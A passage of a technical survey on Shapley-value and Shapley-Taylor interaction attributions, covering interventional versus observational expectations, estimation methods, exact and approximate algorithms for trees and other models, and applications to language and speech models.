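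Frye and colleagues also show what observational values mean for a very good model. If the model outputs the true probability of an outcome $y$, then $v(S)$ is the probability of $y$ given the features in $S$, and the main effect of feature $i$ is $P(y\mid x_i)-P(y)$. They checked the corresponding result for Shapley values on survey data, predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the observational Shapley values of the original forest.

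### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues think both expectations are right, for different purposes. They work with linear models, where the interventional Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, with $\mu_i$ the mean of feature $i$. For the observational version they assume normally distributed features, so the expected values of the absent features are linear in the known ones. The Shapley values then take the form

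$$\phi(x)=\beta T^{(\mu)}\mu+\beta T^{(x)}x,$$

where the matrices $T^{(\mu)}$ and $T^{(x)}$ depend only on the covariances of the features. Computing them exactly takes time exponential in the number of features, but one computation serves every prediction.

The order-2 main effects need no such matrices. Under the same assumptions they are

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),X_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_i)}\,(x_i-\mu_i).$$

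The fraction is the slope from a simple regression of the model's output on feature $i$ alone. The interventional main effect uses $\beta_i$, the slope with all other features held fixed. These two slopes can have opposite signs.

Chen and colleagues tested convergence by estimating the observational Shapley values of $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ from random samples of feature sets, repeating each estimate 20 times. When the features were independent, every estimate was exact. The stronger the correlation, the more samples the estimates needed to converge.

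Their mortality model does not use body mass index, but the observational explanation also depended on whether the analyst included that feature among the players. Including it lowered the importance of the other features. Order-2 main effects would not have changed, since each involves only one feature, but the pair attributions would have.

In their first use case, a bank, they trained a logistic regression to predict default using data from the lending site LendingClub. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their population means, starting with the highest. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. They conclude that the explanation should be true to the model for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

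That result was certain in advance because the model is linear in the log odds. Setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly its interventional Shapley value, so no other ranking can do better. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the rest stay the same.

The second use case is the search for genes that affect how patients with acute myeloid leukaemia respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by average absolute Shapley value recovered more of the 40 with the observational expectation than with the interventional one. A biologist wants attributions that are true to the data in this case, because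 the aim is to learn about the disease rather than about this particular regression.

Chen and colleagues then found a faster way to get a similar result. Elastic Net, a regression method that spreads weight across correlated genes, recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso when they explained both models with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas estimating the observational matrices took six hours. By the formula above, ranking genes by observational main effects would take only 1,000 simple regressions and amount to ranking them by their correlation with the model's output. They did not test that ranking.

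They conclude that the choice of expectation should depend on the purpose, and that the interventional one suits most uses of explainable AI because the aim is usually to explain the model. The gene experiment supports the observational side less than it first appears to, because changing the model worked about as well as changing the explanation.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

The main objection to the observational expectation is practical. Kumar and colleagues point out that exact values for $n$ features would require knowing $2^n$ distributions. An analyst has to estimate these distributions, and different estimators give different attributions. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two expectations a catch-22, because the interventional expectation evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs.

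Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) proposed several estimators in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. One assumes that the features are jointly normal. Another uses a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence between features. A third, the empirical method, gives more weight to rows that resemble the input on the known features. The combined methods use the empirical method when at most three features are known, and a normal distribution or copula when more are known.

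In their hardest simulation, a boosted-tree model had ten features with skewed, heavy-tailed and correlated distributions. They measured the average absolute error of the Shapley values:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Interventional (Kernel SHAP) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical, then copula | 0.236 |
| Empirical, then normal | 0.199 |

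In a simpler test with three normal features and a linear model, the interventional method was the least accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. These errors cannot show that the interventional values are wrong, because Aas and colleagues took the observational values as the truth. The linear tests by Janzing and colleagues had a similar flaw, since they took the interventional values as the truth. The table does show that the two expectations can differ greatly and that the choice of estimator also matters.

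Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of bank transactions. The two approaches gave similar values for nearly independent features and very different values for strongly dependent ones. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the observational estimate lowered it most under the interventional one. The correct observational values are unknown for real data like these.

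Estimators of the conditional expectation can be compared even when its true value is unknown. Frye and colleagues take the squared difference between each estimate of $v(S)$ and the model's actual output $f(x)$, and average it over data and feature sets. The true conditional expectation minimizes this average. The LSD data has enough matching rows to compute the minimum, which is 0.0436. Interventional averages score 0.0634, and a generative model that fills in missing features scores 0.0536. A network trained directly to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs almost reaches the minimum, at 0.0441.

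In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object that training such a network is even harder than training the original model. A good average score also does not guarantee accurate interactions, because a pair's discrete derivative combines four values of $v$, and their errors can add up.

Main effects are much easier to estimate because they require only $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i=x_i]$, which is a smooth curve through a scatter plot of the model's output against one feature. Aas and colleagues found that their empirical method works very well when only a few features are known and falls behind when more are known. The objection about estimation therefore applies mainly to pair attributions.

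Better tools have appeared since. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) recommends parametric methods, such as assuming a normal distribution, when the analyst can specify the distribution almost correctly. It finds regression methods slow to train but fast to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the same values with networks pre-trained on many tables. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) leaves confidence intervals for observational values to future work, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* has since developed statistical theory for them when the features are continuous.

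### Why tree paths give something in between

TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, has a "path-dependent" mode that many people call observational. To compute $v(S)$, it follows the input's branch at each split on a feature in $S$. At a split on a feature not in $S$, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

Those shares ignore what the known features further down the tree imply. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows by example that the result is not the conditional expectation, because the algorithm does not normalise by the probability of the known values. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) describes this fault as an implicit assumption that the splitting features are independent of the others.

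The eight-row dataset from the section on the two expectations shows the fault. The model outputs 3 if both features are 1 and −1 otherwise. Suppose its tree splits on feature 1 first, and then on feature 2 if feature 1 is 1. To compute $v(\{2\})$ at $(1,1)$, the algorithm gives each branch of the first split a weight of 1/2, which gives $\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(3)=1$. But three of the four rows with feature 2 equal to 1 also have feature 1 equal to 1, so the correct weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the conditional expectation is 2.

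| Expectation | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Main effects | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Path-dependent, feature 1 first | 2 | 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 first | 1 | 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Observational | 2 | 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5 |

The feature at the top of the tree gets its observational main effect, and the other feature gets its interventional one. Both trees compute the same function, so the middle rows differ only because the training algorithm arranged the splits differently. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that path-dependent values can depend on the tree's structure, while values based on the true interventional or observational expectation cannot. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, two trees make identical predictions, but their attributions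 for one feature have opposite signs.

On the LSD data, path-dependent values roughly tracked the interventional ones. In the table of errors above, TreeSHAP was no closer to the observational values than Kernel SHAP. An analyst who wants either expectation should compute it directly.

### Two compromises

Taufiq and colleagues keep the interventional average but discard unrealistic inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses

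$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\;\big|\;(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\in Z\big],$$

where $Z$ is a region of realistic inputs, such as the smallest one that contains 99.9% of the data. In practice, a classifier that recognises realistic inputs can stand in for $Z$.

They prove that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, their values of $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$. In a Shapley-Taylor explanation, main effects therefore differ by at most $2\delta$ and order-2 pair attributions by at most $4\delta$, however much the models differ outside $Z$.

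The drawback is that ManifoldShap can again give credit to an unused feature. For the two features that are always equal, $Z$ contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so ManifoldShap gives exactly the observational answer. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and let the user adjust it through the size of $Z$. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.85 and the model used only the first. They counted how often each method ranked the unused feature higher, before and after changing the model outside $Z$. This share rose from 0% to over 50% for the interventional method and from 4% to about 10% for ManifoldShap. For the observational method, it was over 30% before the change.

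They also repeated the attack by Slack and others on data about criminal defendants and about crime in US communities. The model used only race inside $Z$ and only two irrelevant columns outside it. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the data and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The interventional and observational versions both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. The observational version did so because those columns correlated with race. However, they gave ManifoldShap the same region $Z$ that the attacker used, which a real auditor would have to guess.

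Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) report both answers instead of choosing. In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, they split each step of the observational calculation in two. When feature $i$ joins a known set $S$, the interventional part is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,x_i,X_{\text{rest}})\mid x_S\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid x_S\big],$$

the effect of setting $x_i$ without learning anything from it. The dependence part is the further change once $x_i$ also informs the guess about the absent features.

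Their example is a risk model that outputs its first feature and ignores the second, where the two binary features agree 70% of the time. The features might be a previous offence and race in a court, or a high heart rate and obesity in a hospital. If both features are 1, the second has an observational Shapley value of 0.1, all of it due to the dependence between the features. From this breakdown, the defendant can see that the model does not use race, and the patient can see that obesity matters through heart rate. The patient's conclusion needs outside causal knowledge, because an association alone cannot show that losing weight would lower anyone's heart rate.

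Michiels and colleagues repeated the bank test with a linear model of Boston house prices. Interventional Shapley values again did better when they set features to their ordinary means. When they instead used the mean given the unchanged features, the interventional part of their decomposition did better. They note that both results follow from the formulas for linear models.

Neither paper tests its compromise on interactions. ManifoldShap defines a characteristic function, so the Shapley-Taylor formulas apply to it directly, but Taufiq and colleagues report only single-feature Shapley values. Michiels and colleagues say they are not concerned with interactions in the model. Their split carries over to main effects, where $S$ is empty. The interventional part is the interventional main effect, and the dependence part is the difference between the observational and interventional main effects.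 Splitting pair attributions would need a new definition. *InstaSHAP* addresses a related problem by separating synergistic from redundant interactions among correlated features.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree partly about whether an explanation should describe how the program responds to its inputs or what the features reveal about its output. Most of the experiments do little to settle this, because the loan test and the simulations by Aas and colleagues each scored the methods by a measure that one expectation satisfies by definition. A better test would give both kinds of explanation to auditors or doctors and measure which kind improves their decisions more. Realistic inputs may not matter much for clarity, since the variant that analysts rated clearest in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* produces even more unrealistic inputs than the interventional expectation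 does.

A model's behaviour on unseen combinations of inputs matters if it could receive them in use, for example through an online form that accepts any values, but not if a database rules them out by guaranteeing that two columns always agree. To estimate how much unrealistic inputs affect the explanation, an analyst can also train several models that predict equally well and compare their interventional main effects. If these agree, unrealistic inputs probably have little effect. Differences as large as those among the four models above would support the observational side, provided that the models behave alike on real data.

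The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can know the conditional distribution well enough. For main effects, people usually can, and a scatter plot is enough to check the estimate. But with 50 features, more than half the weight in an order-2 pair attribution falls on cases where at least a dozen other features are already known. Held-out error can show which estimator is better on average, but there may be no similar rows to check the estimate against for any single prediction.

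## Computing the index and using it on trained models

Computing the main effects of an order-2 explanation requires $n+1$ values of $v$, but computing the exact pair attributions generally requires all $2^n$. Under the interventional expectation with 1,000 background rows (the data that fill in the absent features), each value takes up to 1,000 model runs. For 20 features, that is up to about 20,000 runs for the main effects and about a billion for the pairs.

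Computing exact pairwise indices is practical only with few features or with a model, such as a decision tree, whose structure makes most of the runs needed unnecessary. For most other models, the analyst has to estimate the indices.

### An exact algorithm for decision trees

Laberge and Pequignot compute the order-2 index exactly for a tree in the baseline game, which compares an input $x$ with one reference input $z$. A tree outputs the value of the leaf that an input reaches, so it is a sum of functions, one per leaf, each equal to the leaf's value $c$ if the input passes every split on the way there and 0 otherwise. Because the index is linear, we can compute it for each leaf's function separately and add the results. For a forest, we average the indices over the trees.

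Take one leaf and go through the splits on its path, asking whether $x$ and $z$ each turn towards the leaf.

- If both do, the split has no effect on the comparison.
- If neither does, no mixture of $x$ and $z$ can reach the leaf, so it contributes nothing.
- If only $x$ does, the feature must be present. Put it in a set $P$.
- If only $z$ does, the feature must be absent. Put it in a set $Q$.

A feature can end up in both sets. Suppose the path requires an age over 30 and later an age under 50, with $x$ aged 60 and $z$ aged 20. Neither age passes both splits, so this leaf contributes nothing either.

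For every other leaf, the game is worth $c$ if the known features include all of $P$ and none of $Q$, and 0 otherwise. Features outside $P$ and $Q$ are dummies. The discrete derivative for a pair is then non-zero for only one set $T$ of the remaining features. If both members of the pair are in $P$, for example, $T$ must contain the rest of $P$ and nothing from $Q$. The whole weighted average in the closed form shrinks to a single term. With $a$ features in $P$ and $b$ in $Q$, the rules are:

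| Group | Attribution from this leaf |
|---|---|
| Feature $i$, if $P=\{i\}$ | $c$ |
| Feature $i$ in $Q$, if $P$ is empty | $-c$ |
| Two features in $P$ | $2c\,(a-2)!\,(b+1)!/(a+b)!$ |
| Two features in $Q$ | $2c\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$ |
| One feature in each | $-2c\,(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$ |

All other attributions are zero. The pair entries here are twice those in Laberge and Pequignot's matrix, which splits each pair's value equally between two cells.

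### A small tree by hand

Suppose a tree predicts the risk of default in percent. The applicant has an income of 30,000, a debt of 25,000 and an age of 25. The reference person has an income of 60,000, a debt of 10,000 and an age of 45. The tree has four leaves:

| Leaf | $c$ | $P$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under 40,000, debt over 20,000, age under 30 | 60 | income, debt, age | – |
| Income under 40,000, debt over 20,000, age 30 or more | 30 | income, debt | age |
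| Income under 40,000, debt 20,000 or less | 20 | income | debt |
| Income 40,000 or more | 10 | – | income |

The applicant reaches the first leaf and the reference person the last, so there is a difference of 50 to explain. Applying the rules gives:

| Leaf | Income | Income and debt | Income and age | Debt and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| 20 | 20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
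| 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Debt and age have main effects of zero, since neither changes the prediction for someone with the reference person's high income. The four totals add up to 50. Debt and age also have no interaction of their own, and their 10 is a third of a three-way coefficient of 30, which does not need to be computed separately.

### Running time

The algorithm builds $P$ and $Q$ as it goes down the tree, which lets it skip branches. If $x$ and $z$ take the same branch at a node, the algorithm follows only that branch. If they take different branches, it follows $x$'s branch when the node's feature is already in $P$ and $z$'s branch when the feature is already in $Q$. It visits both branches only when $x$ and $z$ take different branches and the feature is in neither set.

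Laberge and Pequignot give a running time of $O(I+Ld)$ for computing Shapley values on a tree with $I$ internal nodes, $L$ leaves and $d$ features. The Shapley-Taylor version takes $O(I+Ld^2)$ because it loops over pairs of features at each leaf. In practice, the depth of the tree can replace $d$, because a path cannot involve more features than it has splits. An ensemble of 100 trees, each with depth 6 and 64 leaves, therefore needs at most 230,400 updates per reference input, regardless of how many features the data have.

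The standard software is even faster for Shapley values, because it passes contributions up the tree instead of looping over features at the leaves. Laberge and Pequignot found that this shortcut does not work for Shapley-Taylor indices.

Running the algorithm once for each background row and averaging the results gives interventional attributions, but there is no such shortcut to observational ones.

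Software often turns a categorical feature such as "type of pet" into separate yes-or-no columns for dog, cat and hamster. Mixing two rows column by column could then produce a pet that is both a dog and a cat. Laberge and Pequignot solve this for Shapley values by treating all the columns of one feature as a single player. The leaf game keeps its form, so the pair rules above also work for these groups.

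### A faster method for path-dependent trees

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) speeds up path-dependent TreeSHAP, whose values depend on how the tree arranges its splits. Let $B_p$ be the expected discrete derivative of a pair when each other feature is present with probability $p$. The Shapley interaction index is the integral of $B_p$ from 0 to 1. For a tree, $B_p$ is a polynomial of low degree, so a weighted sum of its values at a few fixed points gives the integral. Wettenstein and colleagues find that eight points are enough to reach machine precision. On 12 benchmark models, their method computed pair values 4 to 58 times as fast as the older algorithm on an ordinary processor.

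They do not compute Shapley-Taylor, but would need only a small change to do so. The Shapley-Taylor density is $2(1-p)$ instead of 1, so each of the eight weights would be multiplied by $2(1-p)$ at its point. The extra factor raises the degree of the polynomial by one, but eight points would still be exact for any tree with at most 16 different features on a path. The main effects would need an easy separate calculation.

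### Sampling orderings and sampling sets

For models without such structure, the simplest estimator averages over a random sample of orderings instead of all of them. The estimates sum to the correct total even if only one ordering is sampled.

The problem is that each ordering uses many values of $v$. The derivatives involve every set containing the first $k$ features in the ordering plus one later feature, for $k$ from 0 to $n-1$. With the empty set, that makes $n(n+1)/2+1$ values, or 106 for a 14-word sentence. Sixteen of them (the empty set, the single words and the full sentence) are the same in every ordering, which leaves 90 new ones each time.

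*SHAP-IQ*, by Fumagalli and colleagues, samples sets instead of orderings. It starts by rewriting the index as a sum over all sets of features. For a pair at order 2, this is

$$I_{\{i,j\}}=\sum_{T\subseteq N}\pm\,\frac{2}{n\binom{n-1}{|T\setminus\{i,j\}|}}\,\big(v(T)-v(\emptyset)\big),$$

with a plus sign if $T$ contains both features or neither, and a minus sign if it contains only one. The value $v(T)$ no longer belongs to a particular pair. A single model evaluation updates the estimates for all 91 pairs of words in the sentence, each with its own sign and weight.

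The method computes the terms for the smallest and largest sets exactly, since there are few of them, and samples the rest. It divides each sampled term by the probability of drawing its set, which makes the estimate correct on average. For $K$ samples and a variance $\sigma^2$ per sample, the probability of an error larger than $\epsilon$ is at most $\sigma^2/(K\epsilon^2)$. Halving $\epsilon$ with the same guarantee therefore takes four times as many samples. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that the Shapley-Taylor estimates sum to the correct total.

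SHAP-IQ was tested on 50 film reviews of 14 words each, scored by a small language model, and on artificial games with 30 features. It estimated Shapley-Taylor attributions clearly more accurately than sampling orderings did, both for triples of words in the reviews and for pairs of features in the artificial games. For Faith-Shap, regression did better on the reviews and SHAP-IQ did better on the artificial games.

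A 14-word review has 16,384 subsets, which was also the largest budget in the test. An analyst who can use that budget might as well compute the index exactly for a text that short.

### Tensor networks

A table of all $2^n$ values of $v$ is sometimes regular enough to compress. A tensor train stores it as a chain with two small matrices for each feature, one used when the feature is in $S$ and the other when it is not. Multiplying the matrices for a given $S$ in order along the chain gives $v(S)$. With 20 features and 10 by 10 matrices, the chain holds about 4,000 numbers instead of about a million.

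Hasegawa and Okada show that a parallel computer can calculate Shapley-Taylor attributions exactly and quickly if the model and the data distribution are both given as tensor trains. This works because the weight of a set depends on how many features outside the pair it contains, and a tensor train is a chain that can carry this count from one feature to the next. For general tensor networks, which may connect the features in any pattern, they prove that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

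Their contribution is theoretical, and they report no experiments. They acknowledge that the matrices may have to grow exponentially for some models. The printed weights for single features contain the misprint described earlier, so an implementation needs the correct ones. These are simpler, so the result about speed still holds.

Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, train a tensor network to approximate the model near the input and explain the network instead, so the model itself need not have this form. To get a pair's interaction, they switch the two features on and off while giving all the others the same partial presence $t$. The result is a polynomial in $t$, and its values at $n-1$ points are enough to recover the total of the pair's discrete derivatives for each size of $T$. This takes $4(n-1)$ runs of the network,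 or 36 for ten features.

Their experiments cover Shapley values and the Shapley interaction index. On a diabetes dataset, they measured the cosine similarity between estimated and exact attributions, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional. KernelSHAP-IQ is a regression-based estimator.

| Method | Single features | Pairs | Triples | Time for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor network | 0.994 | 0.637 | 0.143 | 3.9 ms |
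| KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 evaluations | 0.990 | 0.498 | 0.085 | 87.5 ms |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 evaluations | 0.980 | 0.633 | 0.175 | 633 ms |

The tensor network takes 69 ms to compute the pairs, including a share of the training time. Heidari and colleagues report speedups of 25 to 1,000 times at comparable accuracy. The method is fast, but a cosine similarity of 0.64 is poor, and the values for triples are close to useless under every method. The real-data models have only 8 to 10 features, so an exact calculation would need at most 1,024 values of $v$.

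The method would be easy to convert to Shapley-Taylor because it already finds the total derivative for each size of $T$, and only the final weights would change. Its error bound would also apply. If the imitation is within $\epsilon$ of the true $v$ for every set, a pair attribution is off by at most $4\epsilon$.

### Surrogate trees

Thies and colleagues extend the exact tree calculation to models that are not trees. Their method, ProxySHAP, evaluates $v$ on a sample of sets and trains boosted trees to predict $v(S)$ from a list of zeros and ones that records which features are present. It then computes the trees' interactions exactly. This takes only one comparison of the kind described earlier, in effect between an input of all ones and a reference of all zeros. Because the trees approximate the game rather than the model, $v$ can come from an interventional expectation, an observational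 one or a masked sentence.

ProxySHAP does cover Shapley-Taylor. At order 2, its formula agrees with the leaf rules above, and it extends to any order. A leaf contributes to a group of exactly $k$ features the amount

$$c\,(-1)^u\,k\,B(a+u-k+1,\;b-u+k),$$

where $u$ is the number of group members in $Q$, all members are in $P$ or $Q$, and $B$ is the Beta function. Thies and colleagues list no earlier interventional tree algorithm that computes Shapley-Taylor, which overlooks the one that Laberge and Pequignot published in 2022.

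Because the trees may fit $v$ badly, an optional second step estimates the interactions in the difference between $v$ and their predictions, using the same kind of sampling as SHAP-IQ, and adds them back. With enough data this removes the bias, but it adds noise. For the Shapley interaction index, the bound on the variance grows like $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of sampled sets. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than $n^{k-1}$.

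On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than its main competitors, often by several orders of magnitude. The benchmark covers the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices but not Shapley-Taylor. I expect a similar pattern there, since all of these indices are weighted sums of the same Möbius coefficients and a good approximation of $v$ helps in estimating them all. Many of the tabular datasets use boosted-tree models, which may favour a tree surrogate, but the advantage persisted for neural networks.

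| Method | What it explains exactly | Shapley-Taylor? |
|---|---|---|
| Laberge and Pequignot | A tree against a reference input | Yes, order 2 |
| Wettenstein and colleagues | A tree, path-dependent | No, but new weights would suffice |
| SHAP-IQ | Nothing; estimates from sampled sets | Yes, tested |
| Hasegawa and Okada | A model in tensor-train form | Yes, untested |
| Heidari and colleagues | A tensor-network imitation | No, but new weights would suffice |
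| Thies and colleagues | A tree imitation of $v$ | Yes, errors not reported |

### Which orders can be estimated: the checkerboard test

All of these methods depend on accurate values of $v$, and under the interventional expectation those values are usually estimated from a limited number of background rows. Bordt and von Luxburg use checkerboard functions, whose interactions are known, to test which orders of interaction an analyst can estimate. The output of a $k$-dimensional checkerboard depends on the colour of the square that contains the input, and changing any one feature by one square flips the colour. If the colours count as 1 and −1 and the features are independent and uniform, knowing fewer than $k$ features gives no information about the output, so the only interaction is among all $k$ features.

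We can work out how hard it is to see this. Explain an input on a square with value 1, using $M$ random background rows. For each feature, a row has an even chance of lying on a strip that would flip the colour. In the baseline game for that row, a group of $s$ features has a Möbius coefficient of $2^s$ or $-2^s$ if all $s$ features would flip the colour, which happens with probability $2^{-s}$, and 0 otherwise. The average of the squared coefficient is therefore $4^s\cdot2^{-s}=2^s$, and the estimate from $M$ rows has a standard error of about

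$$\sqrt{2^s/M}.$$

For a ten-dimensional checkerboard and 1,000 rows, this gives:

| Size of group | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard error | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 1.01 |

The error in the ten-way coefficient is as large as the coefficient. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 100,000 rows, while 400 are enough for a pairwise coefficient. More computing time on the same 1,000 rows would not help, because the calculation would only reproduce the errors in $v$ more precisely.

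An order-2 Shapley-Taylor explanation avoids the ten-way coefficient and splits its value among 45 pairs. Each pair should get 0.022, and a similar calculation gives a standard error of 0.014 with 1,000 rows, so a single pair would hardly stand out from the noise. The checkerboard is an extreme case, but the variance doubles with each additional feature, which is a good reason to distrust high-order attributions based on a few hundred rows.

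### What a missing word is

Most published applications of the index concern language, where the features are words. To represent a word as absent, the analyst deletes it or replaces it with a mask symbol. In both cases $v$ is a baseline game, so the results depend on this choice.

The fully masked sentence has a particularly large influence. Suppose a different mask raises its score by $c$ and changes no other score. Every main effect then falls by $c$, because each is measured from $v(\emptyset)$. Every pair attribution rises by $2c/n$, because the empty set has weight $2/n$ in the closed form. In a 14-word review with $c=0.14$, each main effect falls by 0.14 and each pair attribution rises by 0.02, although the model's scores for real sentences are unchanged.

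Deleting a word also moves the later words to new positions and can produce a different but grammatical sentence, as when "not very good" becomes "very good". Replacing the word with a mask symbol keeps the positions, but the symbol itself may affect the model's output.

### Models with known rules

In the original 2020 paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to a sentiment classifier, a model of house prices and a question-answering model. They assessed the results qualitatively, by judging whether individual interactions made sense. The film reviews in the SHAP-IQ experiments can be read the same way. In one review, the pairs "is, not" and "not, bad" and the triple "'ll, love, this" raise the score strongly, as measured here with n-Shapley values. These interactions are plausible, but that is only weak evidence that they reflect how the model works, since a model could reach a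 sensible score in a way that no reader would guess.

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested several interaction methods on tasks where the correct answer was known. They generated artificial languages from formal grammars and trained models to classify the strings perfectly. They then compared how well each method recovered the rules of the grammar. Some methods succeeded, but only under specific configurations.

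An invented example shows how much the replacement for absent symbols can matter in a test like this. Suppose a model accepts a string of four letters if the second half repeats the first, as in "abab". The rule links positions 1 and 3, and positions 2 and 4. A good explanation should therefore give those two pairs more than the other four. Here are the order-2 Shapley-Taylor attributions for "abab" under three assumptions:

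| Absent letters | Each letter | Each linked pair | Each other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filler symbol, which the model treats as one more letter | −1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| A filler symbol, and the model rejects any string that contains it | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random letters from an alphabet of ten | 0 | 0.225 | 0.135 |

In the first row, a string of four fillers satisfies the rule, so the prediction equals the baseline and the attributions sum to zero. The linked pairs still stand out clearly in that row, but not at all in the second, even though the model follows the rule perfectly on real strings. Random letters give the right ranking with less contrast.

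Perfect accuracy on real strings does not distinguish the first two cases, because the models differ only on strings with fillers. If the index fails to recover the rule, the cause may therefore be the index itself, the replacement or the model's behaviour on unfamiliar input. Trying several replacements on the same model helps separate these causes.

### Syntax, idioms and speech sounds

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2024) applied order-2 Shapley-Taylor interactions to models trained on natural language and on speech in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*. The correct interactions for such models are not known, so the researchers compared the interactions they computed with structures that linguists had already described.

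In language models that predict the next word, the strength of the interaction between two words was related to how close the words are in the syntactic structure of the sentence. Both these models and models that fill in masked words showed interactions in idioms, where the meaning of the phrase does not follow from its words. An additive model could not handle a phrase like "kick the bucket" correctly, because neither "kick" nor "bucket" has anything to do with death on its own.

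In speech models, the features are short stretches of sound. Speakers adjust a vowel to the consonants around it, so a listener needs both to identify either one. Singhvi and colleagues found stronger interactions where a neighbouring consonant is likely to affect a vowel or a vowel-like sound such as "w". This is good evidence that the model combines neighbouring sounds where phoneticians would expect it to.

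These findings are averages over many pairs, so they are more robust than readings of single sentences. Errors in individual attributions matter mainly when they are related to syntax. For example, words that are close in the syntax also tend to be close in the sentence, so a fair comparison needs pairs at the same distance. Masking half of an idiom may also leave a stranger sentence than masking half of an ordinary phrase, and some of the measured interaction could be due to that.

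Researchers have since applied Shapley interactions to larger models, though often with other indices. Thies and colleagues cite a 2025 study of how metaphors affect a language model's inferences and another on composing prompts to detect social bias. They also use a Banzhaf index to explain how CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, combines parts of an image with words. They tested this on 200 image-caption pairs, most with 60 to 72 features. Computing exact values is infeasible with so many features, so they scored the explanations by how the model's output changed as they inserted or deleted the features ranked most important.

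A test like that can show that an explanation predicts the model's response to masking, but not that masking was the right choice, because the test and the explanation use the same replacement. Agreement with linguistics supports the explanations in general but cannot confirm any particular number. To check a specific claim, such as that a model treats "not" and "bad" as a unit, an analyst can repeat the calculation with a different mask and then compute the order-3 indices to see how much of the pair's value belongs to larger groups. The analyst can also replace "bad" with "good" in the sentence, a check that needs no mask.
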